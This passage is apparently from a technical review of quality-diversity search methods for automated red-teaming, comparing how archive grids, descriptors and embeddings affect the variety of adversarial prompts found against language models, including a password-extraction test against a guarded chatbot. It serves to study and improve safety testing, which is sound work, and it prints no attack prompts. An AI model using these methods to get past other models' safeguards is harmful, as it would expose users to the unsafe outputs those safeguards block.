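Every reinforcement learning run started from an attacker fine-tuned with GEM. REINFORCE raised the attackers' QD-scores but slightly lowered their coverage, a milder version of the narrowing that Tava measured. QDRT nearly filled the grid. Naming the cell during fine-tuning had already brought coverage to 75–83%, so the rest of the method added 15 to 21 percentage points.

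QDRT's QD-scores were 22% to 29% higher than those of GFlowNets, mainly because QDRT filled more cells. Its elites were about as strong on average. The average fitness of a filled cell, calculated by dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells, was 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for GFlowNets on the Llama target, 0.62 and 0.67 on Gemma, and 0.86 and 0.82 on Qwen.

In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues added QDRT's parts one at a time. Training several attackers without descriptors beat both single-attacker methods. Storing old prompts in a grid improved the results, and rewarding prompts that landed in the requested cell improved them again. Some of QDRT's lead therefore comes from having several attackers, but the descriptors also contribute.

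### Grading a method on its own grid

QDRT's coverage and QD-score use the same 154 cells as its reward. REINFORCE and GFlowNets receive no information about these cells, so QDRT should reach more of them. The result confirms that the training worked, but it doesn't show whether the prompts would be more varied when measured with a different set of cells.

Wang and colleagues tested part of this problem by having Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had played no role in the training or main evaluation, relabel the attack styles of the finished prompts. QDRT's QD-scores fell by 2% to 10% but were still 25% to 34% higher than those of GFlowNets, so the lead is unlikely to come from the quirks of one labeler. But the new labeler chose from the same eleven styles, and the researchers leave tests with other categories to future work.

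They also tested larger models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat, with the prompts found against Gemma-2-9B, and QDRT's prompts transferred best. This test changed the target models but still compared coverage and QD-score on the original grid.

A measure without categories can also make the comparison unfair. The GFlowNets method keeps its stored prompts a minimum distance apart in wording and embedding, so a score based on embeddings would favor it. A more convincing test would use several measures that neither method optimizes, such as a second set of categories written by people who had not seen the first.

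#### Coverage and failures can disagree

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared MAP-Elites with several other attack methods, giving each 15,000 queries. The grid has 25 by 25 cells. One axis is how indirectly a prompt makes its request, and the other is how much authority the writer claims. A language model scores each prompt on both axes. Fitness is the highest score that two judge models give the response in any of ten harm categories, and a cell counts as failing if its elite scores above 0.5.

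| Target | Coverage, MAP-Elites | Coverage, PAIR | Failing cells, MAP-Elites | Failing cells, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.0% | 61.4% | 370 | 291 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.3% | 63.2% | 146 | 73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72.3% | 58.6% | 0 | 0 |

On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR covered far more of the grid than MAP-Elites, although PAIR had no archive and no information about the axes. Half of MAP-Elites' mutations were designed to move a prompt along one of these axes, which should have helped its coverage. An explicit grid is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for broad coverage.

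MAP-Elites nevertheless found twice as many failing cells on that target. About 64% of the cells it filled were failures, compared with 18% for PAIR. This result is more useful to a tester looking for failures. The highest coverage in the table, on GPT-5-Mini, included no failing cells.

370 failing cells may not be 370 different failures. The axes describe how a request is framed, not its topic, so one harmful request framed in many ways could fill much of the grid. The 100 seed prompts covered all ten harm categories, but no rule keeps every category in the archive.

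Small differences in these results, such as the lead of 1.6 points on Llama-3-8B, could easily be chance. In a separate test with 3,000 queries on Mistral Large 3, coverage averaged 27.9% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8 points. The published table also contains at least one error. For GCG, an attack that uses the target's gradients, it lists 7.2% coverage on Llama-3-8B, which is 45 cells, but also lists 173 failing cells.

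### Random search and repeated sampling

A grid is worth using only if it works better than simply asking for more prompts. Munshi and colleagues included a random baseline, which filled only 5.3% of the grid on Llama-3-8B and 0.8% on GPT-OSS-20B (five cells from 15,000 queries). They do not describe how they drew the random prompts, so the low coverage may reflect a narrow source of prompts more than the value of an archive.

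Santos, Julia and Nascimento (2025) define the random baseline better in *Diverse Prompts*. They built prompts for seven reasoning tasks from a grammar, a set of rules that determines whether a prompt includes a role, worked examples and a request to reason in steps. Fitness was the share of 50 task questions that a model answered correctly. They ran MAP-Elites and random sampling from the grammar on each of the 28 combinations of task and model, and measured coverage across number of examples and depth of reasoning.

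In 21 of the 28 cases, MAP-Elites filled more than 60% of the grid with prompts that scored above 55%. Random sampling did so in 6. The difference was statistically significant in 7 cases, all from two of the tasks. The grammar's structure probably explains part of the gap. Adding an example means applying the same rule again, so if the program picks rules with equal probability, the chance of reaching a given number of examples halves with each additional example. Random sampling therefore seldom produces prompts with many examples, while MAP-Elites can add an example to a prompt that already has several.

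On a logical deduction task, both methods filled exactly 20% of the grid with good prompts for all four models. Almost none of the good prompts contained examples. An archive offers no advantage when most cells have no good solution.

These results support using MAP-Elites to explore a grid, but they provide little evidence about mode collapse in language models. Santos and colleagues used no language model to write or mutate prompts, so the search did not have to overcome a model's tendency to produce typical outputs. The tasks were ordinary questions, and the coverage measure again used features that the search itself varied.

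Comparisons with repeated sampling from a language model have had mixed results. MAP-Elites did better on the gloomy quotations, but human raters scored the two methods almost equally in the creative writing study. In T-MAP's tests, nearly every successful prompt written from scratch led to a new sequence of tools, but so few prompts succeeded that the archive search found more than three times as many sequences. A shortage of strong solutions may therefore limit repeated sampling more than a lack of variety does.

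To isolate the effect of the descriptors, an experiment would have to vary whether the prompt names a cell independently of whether the model starts from an archived parent.

| | Cell named | No cell named |
|---|---|---|
| Parent from the archive | Rainbow Teaming | Ordinary MAP-Elites with a language model |
| No parent | Rainbow Teaming without stepping stones | Plain repeated sampling |

All four versions should use the same model, the same judge and the same number of calls, and the comparison should include at least one measure of variety that does not depend on the grid. None of the failure searches described so far tests all four versions. The Rainbow Teaming ablations compare the two versions in the left column, which differ only in their parents, so they show the value of an archive but do not test the value of labels. The closest evidence on labels comes from the poems in the creative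 writing study, where asking directly for each kind of poem worked about as well as an archive search with named cells.

### What a grid prevents

Naming cells in the prompt counteracts a model's repetition as long as the model can write what the label describes. The fine-tuning results suggest a coverage gain of roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, and the poem results suggest that much of the benefit may be available without an archive. The model can still repeat itself within a cell, and varying the parents or seeds seems to be the better remedy for that.

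QDRT is good evidence that rewarding a trained attacker for prompts that land in the requested cell can prevent a loss of coverage on the rewarded grid. It is uncertain whether this would also prevent the loss that Tava found, because that loss was largest in the wording of prompts for the same request, which a grid of risks and styles does not measure. Applying Tava's measure to attackers trained with QDRT would test this directly.

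A grid of descriptors does not stop an archive from filling with near-copies. In the one experiment that isolated the effect, a simple text filter prevented most of the near-copies but lowered the success rate by seven points. A tester who reports a full archive should therefore also report how similar its prompts are and how many fit their labels.

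## Whether the choice of descriptors limits the failures found

A tester can find near-copies in a full archive by comparing the texts, but a failure that fits none of the grid's categories is harder to notice because nothing in the archive indicates it. Samvelyan and colleagues list this as a limitation of Rainbow Teaming, whose users must choose the features and categories before the search starts. They suggest that later versions could discover both automatically.

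A fixed descriptor can limit a search in three ways. The search may never target a failure that fits none of the descriptor's categories. Two different failures may fall into the same cell, which keeps only one of them. And a grid fine enough to separate them may have more cells than the search can cover within its budget.

### Failures that belong to no category

The grid for the flour market has three types of disturbance: late information, a supply shock and a dishonest agent. Suppose several honest sellers use the same pricing rule and react to each other's prices, so prices rise until nobody buys. This price spiral fits none of the three types. If the search prescribes its descriptors, every instruction to the mutator names one of those types, so the mutator is never asked for a price spiral. It might still write one while trying to write a supply shock, but the search would then store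 it as a supply shock.

With measured descriptors, the mutator can write the price spiral, but the labeler still has to choose among three types that don't fit. Adding an "other" category would keep the spiral out of the wrong cells, but all unforeseen failures would then compete for the few cells in that category.

Numerical features are safer in this respect, because every scenario has a value for each feature and so belongs to a cell. Fontaine and Nikolaidis's search found the stuck robot arm this way, although no feature described its cause. Unexpected failures can therefore appear in a cell, provided that the mutator can produce them and they are worse than the cell's other failures.

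Even with a numerical descriptor, an archive can lack behaviors that are needed later. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014), MAP-Elites builds an archive of behaviors in simulation, and a damaged robot searches it for one that still works. For a robot arm, the descriptor was the final position of the arm's tip. With this descriptor, the arm adapted in fewer trials than a standard method under all but one of the damage conditions. Under two conditions, however, the movements that would have worked differed so much from normal ones that the archive did not contain them. The researchers attribute this mainly to the descriptor, which they had chosen for its simplicity.

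### Two failures in one cell

The cell for supply shocks that hit half the agents holds a sudden shock at the opening bell, with a fitness of 0.55. The mutator now writes a gradual version: "Each hour, half of the sellers receive a little less flour than the hour before." This leaves 48% of orders unfilled. Both scenarios belong in the same cell, so the algorithm keeps only the fitter one and discards the gradual version. If the gradual version had come first, the sudden shock would have replaced it.

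Suppose the market's operator then adds a rule that pauses trading whenever stocks fall by more than a fifth within ten minutes. The sudden shock now leaves only 6% of orders unfilled, and the cell looks repaired. The gradual shortage never triggers the pause and still leaves 48% unfilled, but the archive has no record of it. A second search, run against the repaired market, could find it because the sudden shock would no longer keep it out of the cell, but that search would need its own budget.

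The loss grows quickly with the number of features that the grid leaves out. If three such features matter and each has two values, every cell can contain 2³ = 8 kinds of failure. Nine cells then cover 72 kinds, but the archive can keep at most nine of them.

One solution is to store several scenarios in each cell, as RainbowPlus does and as Samvelyan and colleagues also suggest. This does not guarantee that the gradual shortage is kept. A cell with two places keeps it only until the mutator moves the sudden shock to five minutes after the opening and that version, scoring 0.54, replaces it. Both places then hold the same failure. To prevent this, the cell needs a rule that keeps its members different from each other, which requires some measure of difference beyond the grid.

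### Too many cells for the budget

The tester could add the missing feature to the grid. The table shows how adding features to the market grid affects a budget of 900 runs split evenly among the cells. In the last column, each cell is assumed to have a severe failure that 2% of the scenarios written for that cell would reveal.

| Features in the grid | Cells | Runs per cell | Chance of finding a given cell's severe failure |
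|---|---|---|---|
| Type and number of agents | 9 | 100 | 87% |
| Also sudden or gradual | 18 | 50 | 64% |
| Also time of day (three periods) | 54 | 17 | 29% |
| Also duration (three intervals) | 162 | 5.6 | 11% |
| Also traders' initial stocks (four levels) | 648 | 1.4 | 3% |

The finest grid would record more severe failures in total, about 18 compared with about 8 for the coarsest, because two failures would rarely fall in the same cell. But with one or two runs per cell, the search has almost no chance to improve on its first find, and an empty or harmless cell is very weak evidence that no severe failure exists there. If each scenario needs four runs to average out chance, the budget covers only 225 scenarios, about one for every three cells.

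*Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (2016) measured this effect with descriptors of 6, 12, 24 and 36 features. The quality of MAP-Elites' solutions fell significantly as the number of features rose. Even with only two intervals per feature, a grid with 36 features would have 2³⁶ cells, or about 69 billion. The paper's alternative divides the descriptor space into a fixed number of regions, however many features there are, and its performance stayed nearly constant. The budget per region no longer shrinks as features are added, but each region covers a wider range of solutions, so less similar solutions compete with each other.

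### When new cells do not lead to better solutions

A descriptor also affects where the search can go. Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015), in *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*, showed that quality-diversity algorithms perform differently depending on how well the descriptor is aligned with fitness, meaning whether trying new descriptor values tends to lead toward better solutions. In a maze, a robot's stopping place is aligned with reaching the goal, because a search that spreads over all stopping places eventually includes the goal. The direction the robot faces is not aligned, because the robot can face every direction without leaving a dead end. This is why some runs in *Quality Diversity* filled the grid but still scored poorly.

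*An Extended Study Of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2016) concludes that a search driven only by an unaligned descriptor cannot discover the best solutions on sufficiently deceptive problems. A market grid that sorted scenarios by how formally they were written would be unaligned. The search could produce formal, casual and chatty versions of every mild disturbance without getting closer to a severe one. Attack styles may have the same weakness if they describe only wording.

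The tester may still want to see results by a feature that is unaligned with quality. *Searching For Quality Diversity When Diversity Is Unaligned With Quality* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) proposes driving the search with several descriptors at once. One descriptor can guide the search toward strong solutions while another supplies the variety the tester wants.

Separate grids also need fewer runs. A single market grid with type, number of agents, speed and time of day has 54 cells, while a grid for type and number of agents has 9 and a grid for speed and time of day has 6. Every scenario competes in both smaller grids, so 900 runs give an average of 100 per cell in the first and 150 in the second. The gradual shortage, which lost its cell in the first grid, can still be kept in the second. However, neither grid separates all 54 combinations, so a gradual shortage and a gradual spread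 of false prices at the same time of day would still compete for one cell in the second grid.

### The same search under different descriptors

The most direct test of how much the descriptor matters is to run the same search several times, changing only the descriptor, and compare the failures found. None of the grid-based searches on language models described so far did this. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) came close with two older kinds of neural network, one that reads handwritten digits and one that steers a simulated car. It mutates inputs by slightly moving the points that define a digit's strokes or a road's center line.

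They also chose the features systematically. Several people looked at existing inputs and independently wrote down the features they noticed, with a rating for each input. They then met to settle disagreements and add anything they had overlooked. Finally, they looked for a formula that matched the human ratings of each feature.

For digits, the assessors first named boldness, smoothness and discontinuity (gaps in the stroke), and added rotation only at the meeting. The best formulas correlated with the human ratings at 0.90 for discontinuity, 0.67 for boldness and 0.43 for rotation. The researchers dropped smoothness because the correlation was 0.05 and even the assessors often disagreed about it. A grid built this way contains only features that somebody noticed and could measure.

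The researchers then ran 30 one-hour searches with each pair of the remaining features, always starting from images of the digit five.

| Descriptor | Misread digits found per run |
|---|---|
| Rotation and boldness | 7,292 |
| Discontinuity and boldness | 2,658 |
| Rotation and discontinuity | 1,163 |

Replacing boldness with discontinuity in the best pair cut the number of failures found to less than a sixth. The search, the network and the time limit were the same, so the descriptor must have caused the difference. But these totals count similar images separately, and the study did not test whether one descriptor led to kinds of failure that the others missed. All three searches found far more failures than two existing testing tools, which found 43 and 111.

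For the car, searches with five different pairs of features found between 140 and 213 failures per run, but runs varied so widely that most of these differences could be chance. The maps differed more. A map based on two features of the driving, average position in the lane and variation in steering, had a clear region where the car nearly always failed, while a map based on two features of the road, the number of turns and the sharpest turn, had no such region. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that features of behavior may be better at showing when a system fails.

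Part of this result has a simpler explanation. The fitness function measured how far the car strayed from the center of its lane, so a map that shows failures where the car drives near the edge partly repeats the definition of failure. A descriptor aligned with the fitness function helps a search make progress, but it can explain little about the failures the search finds.

The digit maps are more informative because boldness and rotation are properties of the input. One map shows that the network is very likely to misread thin fives that lean to the left. A developer can collect more such images, retrain the network, and repeat the search on the same grid to see which cells have improved. This is the main argument for using known categories, and it holds even if they miss some failures.

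A second experiment in *Robots that can adapt like animals* suggests that the choice of descriptor can matter less. A six-legged robot used an archive of gaits to recover from damage, and the default descriptor was the share of time each leg touched the ground. When the researchers replaced it with 11 others, such as ones based on the robot's orientation or the energy used by each leg, performance stayed within 17% of the default. But this performance depends on finding only one gait that works, so a tester who needs every kind of failure could miss many of them even if a similar measure did not drop.

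### Learning the descriptor

AURORA, the method in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021), learns its descriptor from a robot's raw sensor data. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) describes the process as alternating between two phases.

1. Search with the current descriptor and store the sensor data of every solution that enters the archive.
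2. Train an encoder, a program that compresses these data into a few numbers, and use the numbers as the new descriptor. Recompute it for every stored solution, then return to the search.

The encoder can be an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. In experiments reported in *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022), the learned descriptor performed only slightly worse than the hand-written one in MAP-Elites. The main reason to learn a descriptor is to use features of the sensor data that a hand-written one lacks, and Grillotti and Cully also examined whether AURORA can do this.

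In the flour market, the raw data could be every trader's stock at every minute. An encoder would probably separate a sudden shortage from a gradual one, because their stock curves look different. If the log contained only totals at the close, no encoder could tell them apart. So someone still has to choose what to record, as well as the training objective. The objective rewards the encoder for reconstructing most of the data, so a single forged message among thousands of ordinary ones may barely change the descriptor, even if it caused the failure.

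People can also teach the system which solutions are alike. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a method in which people see three solutions at a time and choose the two most similar and the two most different. The method then trains a descriptor whose distances agree with these choices. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) presents a related method, QDHF, and finds that its QD-score rises as the learned measure predicts human judgments more accurately. A tester could therefore check this accuracy on held-out judgments before running the search. For images, a model trained on human judgments was accurate enough to replace people during the search.

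These methods assume that people notice the differences that matter. Readers of market scenarios would probably call a late price list and a dishonest agent different, although both can mislead buyers who never check dates. People also disagree about similarity, and *Diversity from Human Feedback* leaves open how to combine their preferences. A model that imitates the average judge could hide this disagreement.

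### Archives without categories

An archive can also compare solutions by their text embeddings instead of sorting them into cells. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, call this a "dimensionless" version of MAP-Elites. Their solutions are computer programs written by a language model. An embedding model converts each program into 64 numbers, and the algorithm retrieves its closest neighbors from the archive. If the language model then classifies the program as new, the program enters the archive. Otherwise, it competes with its nearest neighbor, and the better one stays.

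In one test, each program attacked a chatbot that was guarding a password. The program had to write a prompt and then extract the password from the reply. Of the seven levels of defense, all methods beat the first two and none beat the seventh, which combined the defenses of levels 3 to 6. The table gives median success rates over four runs on those four levels.

| Method | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
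|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive with novelty and quality | 70% | 70% | 100% | 90% |
| Archive with novelty only | 25% | 80% | 100% | 75% |
| One program improved repeatedly | 70% | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| Repeated requests without feedback | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% |

The search evidently works without a list of attack categories. But most of the gain over repeated requests seems to come from feedback, because improving a single program did nearly as well on three of the four levels. The experiment did not test an archive with a hand-written grid, so it does not show that such a grid would have found less.

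Dharna, Lu and Clune argue that their method can recognize any difference the language model can conceive of, including ones that nobody listed. That is an advantage over a fixed list. But the model compares each new program only with the neighbors that the embedding selects. If two programs do the same thing with very different code, the embedding may place them far apart, and the model may never compare them.

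The evaluation also depends on the embedding. To measure variety, the researchers reduced embeddings of the same kind to two dimensions and counted the filled cells on a 25-by-25 grid. The full method had the highest QD-score on this test. As with QDRT's 154 cells, the measure of success is close to the measure that guided the search.

*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) uses a similar rule to collect recommendations, such as companies for a buyer to acquire, each with a written reason. A language model compares each new recommendation with its three nearest neighbors and decides whether it is novel. If not, a judge compares it with its nearest neighbor without knowing which is new. The full method had the highest average quality in most of the settings where a language model judged quality.

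The number of recommendations left after 1,000 evaluations ranged from 54, for people who might buy an online course, to 789, for research papers useful to a startup. Some of this range is expected because the domains differ, but it also means that the novelty judge determines how finely the archive divides each domain, much as cell size does in a grid. Unlike the number of cells in a grid, the number of recommendations kept can't be known before the search starts, because it depends on hundreds of separate verdicts by the judge.

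Ishida and colleagues also repeated one setting in each of four domains with a different embedding model. The same version of the method did best on quality and archive size each time, which is reassuring, although they ran each test only once. The diversity scores changed greatly. For acquisitions by Disney, the full method's score rose from 0.318 to 0.518 because the new model spreads texts further apart. Diversity scores can therefore be compared only within one embedding space.

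### Descriptors proposed by a language model

A language model can also write the descriptors, which keeps the categories readable. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026) gave GPT-4o a description of a task, such as grasping a mug, and asked for four interesting moments and four quantities to measure. A moment could be the first contact with the mug, and a quantity could be the gripper's position. Each of the 16 combinations of a moment and a quantity became a descriptor with its own grid, and each movement competed in every grid.

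The table compares this method with two other searches, one using a single descriptor proposed by the model and the other using a descriptor written by experts. It shows how many cells of the experts' grid each method filled with successful movements, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Expert's descriptor | One proposed descriptor | Sixteen proposed descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | 5.8 | 140.5 | 375.5 |
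| Open a drawer | 113.2 | 97.0 | 334.4 |
| Turn on a tap | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Push a mug | 109.8 | 137.6 | 140.6 |

The search with the expert's descriptor never did best on its own grid, though it tied on the tap. This is strong evidence that a descriptor that is good for describing solutions can be poor for finding them, as the work on alignment predicts. The proposed descriptors quickly led to many successful movements, which the search could then vary. Garrabé and colleagues expect the expert's descriptor to do best on its own grid in runs longer than the 50 generations they used. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the descriptors, because the fitness functions differed too.

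The researchers limited the descriptors the model could propose. They gave it a list of what the simulator could report, which included positions and orientations, contacts, and the state of joints, and they required each descriptor to be one quantity at one moment. Under the same rules, a model could propose "flour in stock at noon" for the market, which would separate a sudden shortage from a gradual one. It could not propose "how often sellers copied each other's prices", because that covers the whole day.

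### Groups that depend on the similarity measure

In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) tested a search for adversarial prompts that forms its own groups, called species, instead of using a grid. The search uses these species to choose parents. By default, it draws both parents from one species, and when progress stalls, it combines prompts from three species. A species that has not improved for seven generations no longer supplies parents.

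They compared two measures of how different two prompts p and q are. One uses the embedding model MiniLM and calculates

d(p, q) = (1 − cos(p, q))/2,

where the cosine is high for texts that point in similar directions in the embedding space. The other uses a model that estimates whether one text implies another:

d(p, q) = 1 − ½ · [P(p implies q) + P(q implies p)].

They combined each measure with two ways of forming groups. In leader–follower grouping, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the species' fittest member. In density-based grouping (incremental DBSCAN), a prompt can join if it is close to any member that has enough close neighbors, so a species can grow as a chain.

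Density-based and leader–follower grouping can sort the same three market scenarios differently. Scenario A describes a flour shortage, B describes a flour shortage and a late price list, and C describes only the late price list. Suppose the limit for similarity is a distance of 0.10, and the distance is 0.08 from A to B, 0.09 from B to C, and 0.30 from A to C. Density-based grouping can put all three into one species because B connects A and C. Leader–follower grouping with A as the leader leaves C out because C is too far from A.

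Shelar and Desell first sorted 3,139 prompts from earlier searches. They then ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run and the same 50 seed prompts. Llama 3.1 8B was both the mutator and the target, and OpenAI's moderation model scored the responses. The table's first two result columns describe the sorted prompts, and the last two give medians over the ten runs.

| Measure and grouping | Species among sorted prompts | Off-topic members | Species at the end of a run | Mean fitness of the 50 best prompts |
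|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, leader–follower | 356 | 0.14% | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embedding, density | 167 | 1.7% | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication, leader–follower | 463 | 6.6% | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication, density | 10 | 80.6% | 2 | 0.80 |

With density-based grouping, the implication measure put 96% of all grouped prompts into one species that mixed unrelated topics, while the embedding put only 14% into its largest species. These figures did not change when the researchers adjusted the similarity limits so that nearly the same share of pairs counted as similar under each measure, so a looser limit does not by itself explain the difference. The implication measure may be a poor fit for prompts because a request, unlike a statement, is neither true nor false.

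The check for off-topic members relied partly on MPNet, another embedding model, so it may have been biased toward the embedding measure. But the researchers also traced prompts back to their seeds and reviewed 1,492 difficult cases by hand, so a bias in MPNet is unlikely to explain the gap between 1.7% and 80.6%.

The effect on fitness is less certain. Density-based grouping had a higher median than leader–follower grouping with both measures, but the 95% intervals for the difference include zero (−0.113 to 0.215 with the embedding and −0.004 to 0.315 with the implication measure). A search without species reached a fitness of 0.60. The configurations also differed in which prompts they retained and allowed as parents, so the grouping rule alone may not explain any difference in fitness.

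The 50 best prompts became more alike during the search in every configuration, as measured by MPNet, and neither grouping method reliably slowed this loss of variety. This suggests that a large number of species should not be treated as proof of variety, but it does not show that a grid would have done better. The study did not include a grid for comparison, and it selected the 50 best prompts by fitness alone, with no places reserved for weaker kinds of prompt.

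Two configurations with the same median fitness of 0.80 found very different prompts. Among prompts scoring at least 0.9, the embedding with density-based grouping had 21 species covering 20 topics. The implication measure with the same grouping had 70 ungrouped prompts from only seven topics, and 34 of those prompts were associated with a single seed. A tester who saw only the fitness values would not know that the second search had mostly found variants of a few failures.

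### Where the choice goes

One clear benefit of removing the grid is that the price spiral among honest sellers could enter an embedding-based archive even though nobody had thought of a category for it. The mutator would still have to write that scenario, but no instruction would steer every scenario toward a listed type.

Someone still has to decide which failures count as the same. A grid is a simple distance measure, in which two scenarios are at distance 0 if they share a cell and 1 if they do not. An embedding with a threshold uses a different distance measure, and a novelty judge decides case by case instead of applying a threshold. *Gaining Insight into Quality Diversity* notes that the idea of quality diversity implies choosing the dimensions on which to measure it. A poor choice can also block the search, and *Towards QD-suite* (2022) describes cases in which a distance function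 that does not match the space of reachable behaviors keeps the search out of parts of that space.

The sudden and the gradual flour shortage could therefore still compete without a grid. Their descriptions share a topic and many words, so a text embedding might place them close together, and the search would again discard the gradual one. It would keep both if it measured distance by hourly stocks. Without a grid, the choice of descriptors becomes a choice of distance measure, and distances are much harder to inspect than a list of categories that anyone can read.

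Changing the embedding model takes less work than writing a new set of categories, though, and a tester can repeat the search with another model to see which failures appear only under one measure. With or without a grid, the tester can also save every scenario that made the target fail, including those that lost their place in the archive, and sort them by a second descriptor after the search without any new runs. That would recover the gradual shortage, but not failures in scenarios that the first descriptor kept the search from writing.
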